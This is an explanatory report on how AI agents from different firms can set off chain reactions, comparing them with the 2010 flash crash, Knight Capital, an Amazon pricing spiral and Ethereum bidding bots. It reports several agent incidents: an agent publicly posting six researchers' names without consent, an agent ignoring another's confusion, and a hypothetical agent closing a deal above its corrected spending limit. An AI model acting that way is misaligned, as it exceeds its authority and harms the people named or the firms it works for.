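The agents' owner could have seen this exchange, since the messages were on the shared chat server. But it used only about 60,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process) over nine days, or fewer than 7,000 a day, which would hardly stand out on a bill. Nobody had a reason to look, so $T_{\text{detect}}$ was more than a week. A cap on the number of replies, like the 30-round limit in the haggling experiment, would have ended the exchange on the first day.

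An earlier incident on the same server led to an unnecessary shutdown. Two agents seemed to be stuck in an endless exchange, and their owner panicked and took Flux down. It later turned out that a user had been prompting the agents every few messages. Between firms, a shutdown like this can cancel a legitimate order and annoy a customer, which gives staff a reason to wait until they are sure.

In a third case, Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself and started posting its source code for comparison. Ash noticed the confusion but did nothing about it, and the episode ended when Flux worked out the mistake after about six minutes. A counterparty's agent can therefore detect a problem without anyone acting on it. The agent would need an instruction to report what it finds and somebody at the other firm to report it to.

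All of this took place in a laboratory whose members knew each other, and the researchers set out to cause the nine-day exchange. Most of the agents' actions also began with a person's request. Scheduled tasks often failed to start, and the agents tended to ask their owners for detailed instructions even when told to act autonomously.

### Agents in public use

Moltbook, a public discussion site that only AI agents are supposed to use, is the largest field case of agents with different owners meeting each other. Shapira and colleagues report that 2.6 million agents registered in its first weeks, but that figure doesn't measure how many of them went on to post or how often a person told them what to write. People had to set up the laboratory agents' access to Moltbook by hand, which is a reason for caution, but there were too few of these agents to estimate how common this was across the site.

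One agent, Ash, caused a small problem when it publicly posted, on its own initiative, an account of its first week of sending emails that named six researchers without their consent. One of them complained, and Ash offered to remove the name, but other people's agents could already have read or copied the post. Ash's owner could have prevented this by reviewing posts before publication, while the people named could find out only afterwards.

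More serious incidents have also affected outside organizations, but none of the three prominent ones that Anderson reviewed in August 2026 was a chain reaction between different firms' agents. Few companies had connected their agents to anyone else's by then, so these cases are weak evidence about how often such failures would happen if many did.

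## What is new compared with algorithmic trading?

Chain reactions between different firms' AI agents have hardly happened yet, but firms' trading programs have reacted to one another for decades. In the US flash crash of 2010, many firms' programs pushed prices down together. In 2012, the US firm Knight Capital took about 45 minutes to stop a faulty program, even though the program was fully under its control.

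### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The main official account is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, by staff of the CFTC, the American futures regulator, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Share prices had been falling for most of the day on worries about Greek debt, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a future whose price follows the S&P 500 share index, so selling it protected the investor against a further fall in the shares it owned.

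Each minute, the program aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would aim to sell 900 in the next, and if 30,000 did, it would aim to sell 2,700. The buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very fast and rarely hold anything for long. Within minutes they were trying to resell the contracts, often to each other. These resales counted as volume, so the program sold faster even though nobody new wanted to keep the contracts.

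The E-mini fell about 3 percent in the four minutes after 2:41. Some traders bought the cheap futures and sold matching shares, which pulled the stock market down too. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the total volume, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200 contracts. The exchange's software then paused E-mini trading for five seconds, and the price steadied soon afterwards.

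Shares took longer to recover. Many trading firms' systems had stopped automatically because of the sharp price moves, and the firms then traded less or left the market. Each firm had good reason to stop, but together they removed buyers that the rest of the market needed. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. By 2:47 the Dow was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9 percent, having lost 600 in five minutes. It regained most of the 600 within 20 minutes, and exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

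The cause remained in dispute. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange where the E-mini trades, defended the investor's order as legitimate and noted that it made up less than 9 percent of volume while it ran. The volume figure is a weak defence, because a program set to sell 9 percent of volume will account for about 9 percent however fast it sells. *The Flash Crash*, a study of the E-mini market, counted 16 high-frequency traders among the 15,422 active that day and concluded that they did not cause the crash. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a British trader with manipulating the market by placing orders he planned to cancel, and the CFTC held him significantly responsible for the surplus of sell orders.

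The official report took almost five months, and a new suspect appeared after nearly five years. The exchange's own software paused trading in the E-mini without waiting for these findings, because the pause depended on a threshold and didn't require anyone to know who was selling or why.

### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in American listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to a software update. Knight's order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent these to exchanges, ran on eight servers. A technician installed the new code on seven but missed the eighth. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that switched that function on. The function originally stopped when an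 order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the part that counted completed shares and didn't retest the function, which would now keep sending orders indefinitely.

In about 45 minutes after trading opened at 9:30, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

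Knight could disconnect its router without another firm's agreement, so the delay came from inside the company. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails with an error message that named the old function. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit. But their monitoring tool did not display limits or raise alarms, and exceeding the limit did not block further orders.

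Staff then tried to find the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function there as well. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Compared with Knight's experience, the paper-cup example looks optimistic in assuming that a single owner needs only 30 minutes to notice the mistake, decide and stop the order.

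An automatic limit could have ended the trading much sooner, and the SEC's market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), adopted in November 2010, already required one. The rule requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits and orders whose price, size or repetition suggests a mistake. The broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year. Knight paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

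### The two settings side by side

AI agents also trade on exchanges, where these protections apply to them. This section compares algorithmic trading with agents that buy and sell elsewhere for businesses and consumers.

| | Trading programs on an exchange | AI agents dealing across firms |
|---|---|---|
| Where they deal | On a venue that receives every order and can pause trading | Often directly with each other, or on one of many marketplaces |
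| What they trade | Standard shares and contracts | Anything the parties can describe in words |
| How trouble shows | A public price moves | There is no shared measure |
| Who can take part | Members and brokers that must apply limits before trading | Anyone with an agent |
| How they behave | According to fixed rules or fitted models | Sometimes differently when given the same request twice |
| What a deal leaves behind | A financial position | Goods, data or services that may set other work going |

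The first row describes a difference of degree. In 2010, American shares already traded on many venues. CME Group called those markets highly fragmented and wanted the same price limits for shares and derivatives such as futures. Conversely, an online marketplace that handles every step of a deal can do much of what an exchange does.

Dealing directly also has an advantage, since a mistake can stay between two firms. If an agent overpays for 500 office chairs, other chair buyers will probably not be affected. Knight's errors, by contrast, gave investors who had nothing to do with Knight better or worse prices. In 37 stocks, its orders made up more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10 percent.

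Standardized contracts make mistakes easier to catch automatically. One E-mini futures contract is the same as another, so a program that checks price and quantity can catch most errors in an order. An agent's purchase may also include a delivery date, a warranty and permission to reuse the customer's data. Suppose an agent buys accounting software at a normal price but agrees that the supplier may sell the customer's records. A limit on price or quantity would not catch this, so somebody would have to read the terms.

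The lack of a public price may matter more. In 2010 everyone in the market could see that something was badly wrong, even if they disagreed about the reason. The firms in the paper-cup example had no such signal. Reid and colleagues suggest that marketplaces monitor how many agents switch sellers at the same time. That would help with the price-switching cycle, but it wouldn't detect a misunderstood order.

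Nothing like Rule 15c3-5 applies to everyone who uses an agent to buy things. Firms can set their own limits, but a limit helps only if it blocks orders that exceed it. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that mistakenly authorizes its agent to spend $20,000, then corrects this to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. Because the agent checked its authority only at the start, it closes a deal above the new limit. Knight's $2 million limit had a similar flaw. It was on record, but the software that sent the orders did not use it.

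The comparison in the last row of the table favors algorithmic trading in one way and agent transactions in another. Knight's unwanted shares had a ready market, and it lost about 7 percent of the $6.65 billion involved. The board in the paper-cup example was useless to anyone else, but the mill didn't cut it for 90 minutes. Each of Knight's trades was complete as soon as it found a buyer or seller.

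### The disagreement over novelty

The Bank of England and the FCA run the AI Consortium, a forum on AI with banks, technology companies and researchers. One of its groups has been studying how AI might speed up the spread of financial trouble from firm to firm. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that in February some members asked the group to consider whether its scenarios posed any risk that algorithmic trading did not already pose. Members also noted that AI systems differ in being non-deterministic, meaning that the same input can produce different outputs, and in their effects of scale. The minutes do not record whether the group settled the question.

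Being deterministic did not make Knight's software safe. It followed fixed rules, and the firm still failed to foresee what it would do. Determinism does make testing more useful, though, because a program that handles a test order correctly will handle an identical order correctly the next day, as long as nothing else has changed. With an agent, a passed test is weaker evidence. If an agent misreads an order once in 1,000 attempts, the chance that it gets through 100 test orders without a mistake is

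$$0.999^{100} \approx 0.90$$

A firm could therefore easily approve the agent and then get about five wrong orders a month if the agent places 5,000. These errors would be harder to notice than Knight's, because people quickly notice a fault that appears in every order.

Agents can also change after they are tested. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You et al., 2026) reviews 185 studies and contrasts conventional trading models, which typically just predict prices or returns, with language-model agents that store experiences and learn from the results of their trades. Some of these systems also change their own strategy code. A limit outside the agent, such as a cap on each order, remains useful because it doesn't depend on the agent behaving the same way every time. Variation can also reduce risk, since agents that respond differently to the same news are less likely to all sell at once.

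The E-mini market had 15,422 traders, while Meta's Muse has more than 10 million users. A typical shopper moves far less money than a trading firm, so the number of users alone is a poor measure of the danger. But supervising each participant as regulators supervise brokers is unrealistic at that scale. One Consortium member proposed focusing on new actors entering traditional systems, particularly in payments and commerce.

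An old risk can also get worse without changing in kind. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) simulated a crash the size of the 2010 crash, then added 400 agents whose model sold when prices fell. The agents deepened the fall from 9.2 to 17.3 percent, with no attacker involved. The result depends on their tendency to sell, which real agents may or may not share. Still, a regulator would have to prepare for a crash almost twice as deep, even if the mechanism were familiar.

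Flash crashes and bank runs are well known, but for Reid and colleagues the new element is that agents could bring fast, large feedback loops to markets outside high-frequency trading. This seems the most convincing case for novelty, since those markets mostly lack exchange-imposed trading pauses and broker-set limits.

### Older links between firms

Electronic data interchange is a better precedent for sceptics than the stock exchange. Companies have used it for decades to send orders and invoices between their computers in agreed formats. A supermarket's stock system can order more soup when supplies run low, and the manufacturer's system can accept the order and schedule production without anyone reading a message. These orders don't pass through a central exchange, and nobody oversees the whole supply chain.

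Advertising is faster still. Reid and colleagues describe exchanges that settle auctions for advertising space within milliseconds, and tools from Meta and Google that automatically set bids and divide advertisers' budgets. Automated bidders also operate in electricity markets, including the software that runs a large Tesla battery in South Australia. Major retailers' pricing systems respond to competitors' prices many times a day.

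Machine speed and the lack of a common overseer probably aren't enough to make commerce unmanageable, since these systems have both and haven't done so. They could make the paper-cup mistake as easily as an agent could. Firms don't usually publicize their mistaken orders, so we can't tell from this history how often such errors occur, only that trade can survive them.

But these older systems are much more restricted than agents. An electronic order has fixed fields, and the two companies normally agree on what the fields mean and test the connection before using it. Setting this up takes work, so companies do it mainly with partners they expect to deal with repeatedly. An advertising auction has an operator and sells one narrowly defined thing. The advertiser usually risks little money at a time, and its budget caps the total.

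An agent can skip most of that preparation. It can read an unfamiliar supplier's website, ask for a discount and agree to terms that neither firm had considered when it set up its software. Freight companies already use agents from the firm HappyRobot to negotiate rates by phone and email, although Reid and colleagues note that the carriers on the other side are still largely human. Electronic ordering is therefore a reassuring precedent for agents that deal with known partners through fixed forms, but much less so for agents that negotiate with strangers.

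### Where agents gain time and where they lose it

Agents leave more time to intervene than trading programs do, mainly at the end of the window. Goods take hours or days to make and deliver, which lengthens $T_{\text{final}}$, and a supplier that hasn't started work can often cancel at little cost. Language models also respond more slowly than trading programs. When two firms deal privately, their mistake doesn't immediately move a price that thousands of other programs monitor.

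Responding to a fault takes longer than in algorithmic trading. Without a public price or standard terms, $T_{\text{detect}}$ grows, and behaviour that varies from one order to the next makes a fault harder to recognize. Without a venue that can pause everyone, $T_{\text{agree}}$ and $T_{\text{halt}}$ grow too. More mistakes also get through because there are no order limits.

Which effect is larger depends mostly on what the agents trade. Suppose that two firms need 240 minutes to notice a mistake, 120 to agree on a response and 30 to stop the deal, or 390 minutes in all. These times are invented. If an agent orders 400 office chairs instead of 40 and the truck leaves after 960 minutes, the margin is

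$$M = 960 - 390 = 570 \text{ minutes}$$

If the agent instead sends a confidential customer list to the wrong company, and the transfer takes one minute, the margin is

$$M = 1 - 390 = -389 \text{ minutes}$$

The firm has far more time to intervene with the chairs than it would with a trading error. With the customer list, it has about as little time as Knight had with its trades, and no exchange or broker's limits to help. Halving all three response times wouldn't protect the list. The firm would need a check before the agent sends anything, or a delay before the other company can open the file.

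## Does the slowness of language models leave more time?

A trading program can react to a new price within microseconds or milliseconds, whereas an AI agent usually needs seconds or minutes for each step. A mistake that has to pass through several agents should therefore spread slowly enough for people to catch it, at least when a single firm can act on what it sees. The slowness helps less when several firms must first agree to stop the agents, because even slow agents can react to one another many times in an hour.

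### How long agents take

Agents spend most of their time waiting for the model to reply. In *Held While Waiting*, Sreenivasa (2026) timed 3,549 steps of customer-service agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The median wait was 2.7 seconds, and 90 percent of waits were between 1.7 and 6.5 seconds. The agents' software took only an estimated 5 to 40 milliseconds per step. Each extra token in a reply added about 19 milliseconds, while a longer conversation history added nothing.

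Most of what a reasoning model writes never reaches the counterparty. In eight customer-service cases that *Exstill* (2026) examined, reasoning made up 86 percent of the agent's tokens. The agent can't call a tool or send a reply until that reasoning is finished.

Tools also add delays. Sreenivasa measured a median of 0.97 seconds for a simple call to an outside service. According to *SPORK* (2026), a paper on speeding up agents, tools took 16 to 37 percent of the total time across three kinds of work. In a web-browsing test, the median call took 1.19 seconds, but one call in 20 took 70 seconds or longer. If these long delays are independent, an agent that makes 20 calls has a 64 percent chance of at least one long delay.

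For whole tasks, *Melo* (2026) reports how long a music service's agent takes to put together a playlist. The web-framework project Ruby on Rails (2026) timed coding agents, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) estimated how long AI models take to produce work such as financial models and board presentations. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* gives figures for trading programs and for TradingAgents, a popular open-source system in which several agents discuss each trade. The figure for TradingAgents is a minimum because the test used its fastest settings.

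| Activity | Typical time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A high-frequency trading program reacts | under 0.0001 seconds | *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* |
| Another trading program reacts | under 0.1 seconds | *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* |
| A customer-service agent waits for one reply from its model | 2.7 seconds | Sreenivasa |
| An agent puts together a playlist | 26 seconds | *Melo* |
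| A customer-service agent completes a conversation | 33 seconds | Sreenivasa |
| TradingAgents decides on a trade | over 4 minutes | *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* |
| A coding agent finishes a task | 5.4 minutes (Claude Fable 5.1) or 9.7 minutes (Claude Opus 5) | Ruby on Rails |
| An agent prepares a business document | 11 minutes (GPT-5.5) or 23 minutes (Claude Opus 4.8) | Artificial Analysis |

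If a mistake passes through ten trading programs that each take 0.1 seconds, it reaches the end in one second. Ten agents that each take four minutes need 40 minutes, which is longer than the 30 minutes the single owner in the paper-cup example needed to stop the order. The gaps between steps also leave time for automatic checks, such as spending limits.

In a crash simulated in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, the price fell less when the agents decided less often. It fell by 35.9 percent when they decided every minute, 24.6 percent with decisions every two minutes, and 17.3 percent with decisions every four. Slower agents gave other traders more time to buy before the next sales arrived.

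### How much faster they are getting

Models are getting faster quickly. In May 2026 the chipmaker Cerebras ran Kimi K2.6, a very large open model, at 981 tokens per second, which VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026) put at 23 times the speed of the median provider. In August, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that ran GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times its standard speed. OpenAI has since extended the service to GPT-6 Astra, according to its documentation page *Fast mode*. EconoTimes' *Same-Rack Test Records 848 Tokens per Second for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026) reported that a single session of that model reached 848 tokens per second in November, up from 596 on the same hardware about a month earlier.

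An agent doesn't speed up as much as its model does. Sreenivasa's measurements imply a fixed delay of about one second per model call. With a 100-token reply and a one-second tool call, a step takes

$$1.0 + 100 \times 0.019 + 1.0 = 3.9 \text{ seconds}$$

At 750 tokens per second, the reply takes 0.13 seconds instead of 1.9, so the step takes about 2.1 seconds. The whole step is less than twice as fast, although the model writes 14 times as fast.

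Long tasks gain more from faster generation. Artificial Analysis estimated that Claude Fable 5 needed 28.5 minutes to produce a business document, with 3.1 minutes spent on tools and the rest on writing 139,000 tokens. At 750 tokens per second, the same work would take about six minutes, half of it spent on tools.

In many uses, the time tools take will limit how much faster agents can get. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten kinds of agent and found that in five of them, tools and the systems around them caused at least as much of the delay as the model. For now, a step that involves another company's website will probably still take a second or more, which is slower than a trading program but faster than a clerk.

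### Rounds matter more than seconds

According to the Bank of England minutes, members of the AI Consortium worried that agents might shorten decision times so much that escalation procedures and kill switches could no longer keep up. This is consistent with the claim that agents are slow, since they are slower than trading programs but still faster than a committee.

The useful measure is how many rounds of reactions fit into the time people need to respond. In the paper-cup example, three firms needed 115 minutes. Agents that react to one another every ten seconds would complete 690 rounds in that time, and agents that take five minutes per round would still complete 23.

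For an invented example, suppose several wholesalers' agents read one another's orders as a sign of a shortage. Each order for stock that nobody needs prompts more such orders, so the total doubles in every round. It starts at $100. If nothing limited the growth, the orders would reach these amounts:

| Time per round | After 10 minutes | After 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | $100 × 2^600,000 | $100 × 2^7,200,000 |
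| 10 seconds | $100 × 2^60, or about $115 quintillion | $100 × 2^720 |
| 5 minutes | $100 × 2^2 = $400 | $100 × 2^24, or about $1.7 billion |

Most of these amounts are absurd because the wholesalers would run out of money long before. The growth stops at the first limit that actually blocks an order:

| Limit | Rounds needed | 1 millisecond per round | 10 seconds per round | 5 minutes per round |
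|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shared budget of $10,000 | 7 | 7 milliseconds | 70 seconds | 35 minutes |
| The supplier's stock of $1 million | 14 | 14 milliseconds | 2 minutes 20 seconds | 70 minutes |
| The wholesalers' combined capital of $100 million | 20 | 20 milliseconds | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 100 minutes |

If the budget is enforced, the loss stays small and it hardly matters how fast anyone responds. If nobody enforces it and the supplier accepts orders for goods it doesn't have, only the wholesalers' capital is left to stop the growth. Agents with five-minute rounds use it up in 100 minutes. When the firms need two hours to notice the problem, agree and stop the orders, their margin is

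$$M = 20 \times 5 - 120 = -20 \text{ minutes}$$

Agents with five-minute rounds still use up the capital before the firms respond, even though their rounds are 300,000 times as long as one-millisecond rounds. With a two-hour response time and 20 doublings, any round shorter than six minutes is fast enough. If rounds took ten minutes, the firms would have 80 minutes to spare and would stop the orders at about $410,000. A firm that could stop everything within ten minutes would stop the five-minute agents at $400, but agents with ten-second rounds would already have used up the capital.

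The firms may also start late. If nobody notices until the total passes $1 million, only six rounds remain before the capital runs out. Those rounds take one minute at ten seconds each, or half an hour at five minutes each.

Doubling every round is a harsh assumption. Engineers call the growth factor per round the loop gain, and at 1.1 instead of 2 the five-minute agents would have reached only $985 after two hours. The ten-second agents would still exhaust the capital, but in 24 minutes instead of about three. If each round shrinks the disturbance, it dies out however fast the agents act. Many mistakes don't form a loop at all. The order for paper cups passed from the café chain to the mill and stopped there, so the time left to intervene depended on how soon the mill cut the board.

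### One round can be enough

Many agents can do damage without reacting to one another. In another test, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* sent a fake headline about a regulatory investigation to about 93 percent of 400 simulated agents, which sold everything they held. Each agent made one decision every four minutes, but the price still fell by at least 5 percent in every run because all the orders arrived within a single four-minute cycle.

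Staggering the agents by giving each its own cycle of one to ten minutes cut the share of runs that crashed to 13 percent, but with 600 agents, 97 percent still crashed.

The slowness also kept a safeguard from triggering. American exchanges pause trading in a large stock when its price moves too far from its recent average. Across 300 simulated runs with the fake headline, trading never paused, because the sales took place over several minutes and the average fell along with the price.

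These results come from a market about as deep as a thinly traded stock's, in which all the agents reacted to the same news. A more varied group of agents might sell less. But an owner who found that one agent took four minutes would still know little about how soon 400 of them could move the market.

### Slow work often goes unwatched

People seldom watch a task that takes 20 minutes. Chang and colleagues also studied 178,799 real sessions from one day and found that agents often waited minutes to hours between steps while keeping their place in the task. OpenAI describes researchers who commonly start a batch of experiments at night and review the results in the morning.

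If a problem starts at 6 p.m. and nobody looks until 8 a.m., agents that take five minutes per round have time for 168 rounds. Because $T_{\text{detect}}$ is 14 hours in this case, the extra minutes from slow models help very little. The two laboratory agents that answered each other for nine days weren't fast either.

An alarm can wake someone at night, but for a deal between two firms it has to reach someone at both. A buyer in Sydney and a supplier in Hamburg may have no working hours in common. Slow agents help most when staff at both firms are at work and know that a deal is under way.

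A slow model can also delay an attempt to stop its trading. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* reviewed 15 published trading systems, none of which described a way to interrupt trading without waiting for the model. A system that takes four minutes to decide to sell may take another four to decide to stop. To avoid this delay, the stop should be outside the model and cut off the agent's access to the market.

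### Slow agents can start fast programs

An agent can leave some decisions to other software. Xia and colleagues describe trading agents that plan for minutes to hours, then pass their orders to an execution algorithm, which might submit an order at once or spread it over five minutes. Other agents turn ideas about the market into program code, test it on past prices and revise it. Once in use, that code can run without calling the model.

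Suppose a retailer's agent spends 20 minutes writing a program that checks a competitor's price every second and adjusts the retailer's own. The program, like the router that caused Knight Capital's losses, needs no language model to run, so each round takes one second even though the agent is slow. If the competitor has a similar program, the two can go through 20 rounds in less time than the agent would need to answer one question about them.

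Handing work to code has safety advantages. A finished program is easier to test than an agent, and code can also stop trading quickly. A simple rule that froze new orders after a sharp fall kept the agents from deepening the simulated crash. Safety depends on whether someone reviews the program before the agent uses it. Xia and colleagues cover only trading, so how often purchasing agents deploy their own code is still unknown.

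### The price of answering first

Competition gives firms a reason to use faster models, even if slow ones leave more time to intervene. Sellers in the Magentic Marketplace simulation gained by answering first. Xia and colleagues write that in fast trading, a decision is worthless if it takes longer to compute than the opportunity lasts. OpenAI advertises Ultrafast as "turning speed into a competitive advantage" and suggests uses such as answering shoppers before they abandon a purchase.

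Faster output from a language model is fairly cheap. OpenAI's pricing page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists output at $50 per million tokens, $100 in a mode that is up to 2.5 times as fast, and $25 for work that can wait. A 5,000-token answer therefore costs 25 cents at the standard rate, 50 cents in the faster mode and 12.5 cents in the slower one. A freight company bidding for a $2,000 load would probably pay the extra 25 cents for speed, but a shop restocking paper towels overnight has no reason to.

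This pricing will tend to keep agents slow in routine work and speed them up where several sellers compete for the same buyer, which is also where one firm's agent is most likely to react to another's. A rule that makes every seller wait the same time before its offer counts would remove the advantage of being fast, but the rule would need a marketplace that can enforce it.

### The missing measurement

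These measurements cover single steps, single tasks or simulated markets. Nobody seems to have published data on how long chains of agents across real firms take to get from an event at one company to the last irreversible action it causes at another.

The available figures give only a rough idea of how quickly a mistake would pass through a chain of agents. Three agents that each need 33 seconds, as in the customer-service test, would pass it along in 99 seconds. Three that each need 23 minutes, as Claude Opus 4.8 did for business documents, would take 69 minutes. Neither sum includes time spent waiting in a queue, overnight between steps or for a manager's approval, any of which could matter more than the model's speed.

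Firms could run a drill to measure how much time they have to intervene. A buyer would send a marked test order through its suppliers' agents, and each company would record when its agent made a commitment it could not freely cancel. Staff would also try to stop the order, and the companies would record how long that took. The response time matters as much as the commitment time, because if the chain takes an hour, a firm that can respond in ten minutes has time to intervene, but a group of firms that needs two hours does not.

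## How do pricing and bidding programs drive each other to extremes?

Two pricing programs can push a price to an absurd level if each sets its price based on the other's. This happened on Amazon in 2011 with a book about flies. AI agents that react to one another's prices can cause the same escalation, and they may get through each round of price changes much faster.

### The $23 million book

In April 2011, Amazon listed 15 used copies and two new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book by the biologist Peter Lawrence. The used copies started at $35.54 and the new ones at $1,730,045.91, as the biologist Michael Eisen recounts in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. Both sellers of new copies were established businesses with thousands of customer ratings.

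Eisen kept reloading the page and worked out the pattern. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of the other seller, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Profnath presumably wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. Eisen suspected that bordeebook had no copy and would have to buy one if a customer ordered it, so it charged more than that copy would cost. Each rule made sense alone, but a full round multiplied both prices by

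$$0.9983 \times 1.270589 \approx 1.268$$

The number of rounds it takes a price to double is therefore

$$n = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln 1.268} \approx 2.9$$

The prices Eisen recorded closely fit this pattern. When profnath charged $1,730,045.91, bordeebook's rule gave about $2,198,177. Two rounds later it should have reached $3,536,674, and the price Eisen saw at the end of the next day was within two dollars of that. Eight more rounds lead to the peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97.

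Nobody recorded when the spiral began. If bordeebook's price had started at $134.97, it would have passed these levels at the following times:

| Bordeebook's price passes | Rounds | One round a day | One round every 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 9 | 9 days | 4.5 minutes |
| $1 million | 38 | 38 days | 19 minutes |
| $23.7 million | 51 | 51 days | 25.5 minutes |

The real spiral went on for days because neither seller was watching. Eisen was watching, but he couldn't change either price. Either seller could have caught the problem by glancing at the listing in the first week. If each round had taken 30 seconds, they would have needed an automatic check.

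The mistake was also unusually harmless, because a listing doesn't commit anyone until a customer buys, and customers avoid overpriced books. They are much quicker to buy underpriced ones.

### Loop gain and delay

The factor 1.268 is the loop gain of the two sellers' rules, or the growth per round. If the gain is $g$, a disturbance of size $d$ becomes

$$d \times g^n$$

after $n$ rounds. Above 1 it grows, and below 1 it dies out.

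Suppose instead that bordeebook had charged $20 plus 80 percent of profnath's price, and profnath had matched bordeebook. The two prices would settle at $100, because 20 + 0.8 × 100 = 100. If a typing error raised one of them to $110, the $10 excess would shrink to $8 after one round, $6.40 after two and about $1 after ten. With a gain of 0.8, the programs would correct the error without anyone having to notice it.

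A gain below 1 doesn't guarantee a sensible price, though. If both sellers had undercut each other by 0.17 percent, the gain would have been about 0.997, and their prices could have settled only at zero. The price would have halved every 204 rounds, which takes almost seven months at one round a day, or 1 hour and 42 minutes at one round every 30 seconds.

When a program's corrections take effect late, it can overshoot in one direction and then the other. In an invented example, a hotel's agent checks its room rate on a booking site every hour and corrects any error it finds. The rate starts $40 too high. If each change appears by the next check, one cut of $40 fixes it. If a change doesn't appear until the second check, the agent still sees the old rate at the first and cuts another $40. The table shows how far the displayed rate is from the correct one.

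| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full correction, no extra delay | $40 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Full correction, one hour's extra delay | $40 | $40 | $0 | −$40 | −$40 | $0 | $40 |
| Quarter of the correction, one hour's extra delay | $40 | $40 | $30 | $20 | $12.50 | $7.50 | $4.38 |

In the second row, the rate swings between $40 too high and $40 too low forever, even though every change is in the right direction. A more cautious agent avoids this, as the third row shows. An agent that kept track of the changes it had made but the site hadn't yet displayed would also avoid it.

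### When reactions are uncertain

Bordeebook's program reacted to every price change by its competitor. An AI agent might react only sometimes, so one price change could trigger three others or none. The important figure is then the average number of changes that each one triggers.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, use a self-exciting process to describe this. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System. In their model, some harmful events happen independently, and each event temporarily raises the chance of others. If every event directly triggers $n$ more on average, those trigger $n^2$, and so on. As long as $n$ is below 1, one original event leads to an average total of

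$$1 + n + n^2 + n^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-n}$$

events, including itself. Suppose three agents a day set a wrong price for reasons of their own. At $n$ = 0.5 the market gets six wrong prices a day, at 0.9 it gets 30, and at 0.95 it gets 60. At 1 or above, the average no longer settles at any finite number.

A small change near 1 therefore has a large effect. Going from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the number of events, but a firm that looked only at its own agent would hardly notice it reacting slightly more often.

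A market's getting through its first few incidents is also weak evidence that it is stable. In this model, if $n$ is 1.5, about 42 percent of chains that start with a single event still die out by chance, and three chains in a row would do so about 7 percent of the time.

Splitting the agents into groups that can't affect one another lowers $n$. If half the events an agent triggers would have been in the other group, the split reduces $n$ from 1.5 to 0.75, and each original event then leads to an average of four events in total. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulations, the rate of events stayed within 1 percent of the formula's prediction in cases where the rate could settle. But they chose the numbers for illustration and describe measuring them in real systems as the main open problem, and nobody yet knows whether $n$ is 0.1 or 0.9 for shopping agents.

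### Bots that outbid each other

Bidding programs have escalated much faster than the two booksellers did. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) documents automated traders competing on Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared public record of transactions). At the time, Ethereum added a block of new transactions about every 15 seconds. The miner who assembled the block normally put the transactions offering the highest fees first.

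In November 2018, someone offered, apparently by mistake, to buy an obscure token at ten times its market price. A bot could buy the token cheaply and resell it to them in a single transaction, for a profit of about $267. Only the first bot in the block would get the money, so two bots began to outbid each other on fees.

The two bots' first bids were about 25 gwei, a unit of the fee rate. Within 14 seconds, one bot had bid 42 times and the other 43, and the last bid was 8,856 gwei. The second bot raised its bid by an average of 15 percent every 0.29 seconds, so the bid doubled about every 1.4 seconds. At its final rate, a transaction as large as the winner's would have cost about $339, more than the prize was worth.

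Neither bot paid that much. The miner included a bid of 134 gwei that the first bot had sent after 4.9 seconds, so the winner paid only about $5. The loser's transaction also went into the block and failed, which cost its owner about $1.50. Because the loser pays too, a bot that is behind can have a reason to raise its bid again instead of giving up.

To prevent bots from flooding the network with messages, the most common Ethereum software passed on a revised bid only if it was at least 12.5 percent higher than the same bot's previous one. Over time most bots settled on raises of 12.5 or 15 percent. Daian and colleagues interpret this as a form of cooperation without an agreement, since the winner keeps more of the prize when bids rise more slowly.

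Feedback doesn't explain all of this, because some bots raised their bids on a fixed schedule without looking at their rival's. This could work better than reacting if news of the rival's bids arrived late. A rule about how to respond to competitors would not have affected those bots, but a maximum bid would have limited them.

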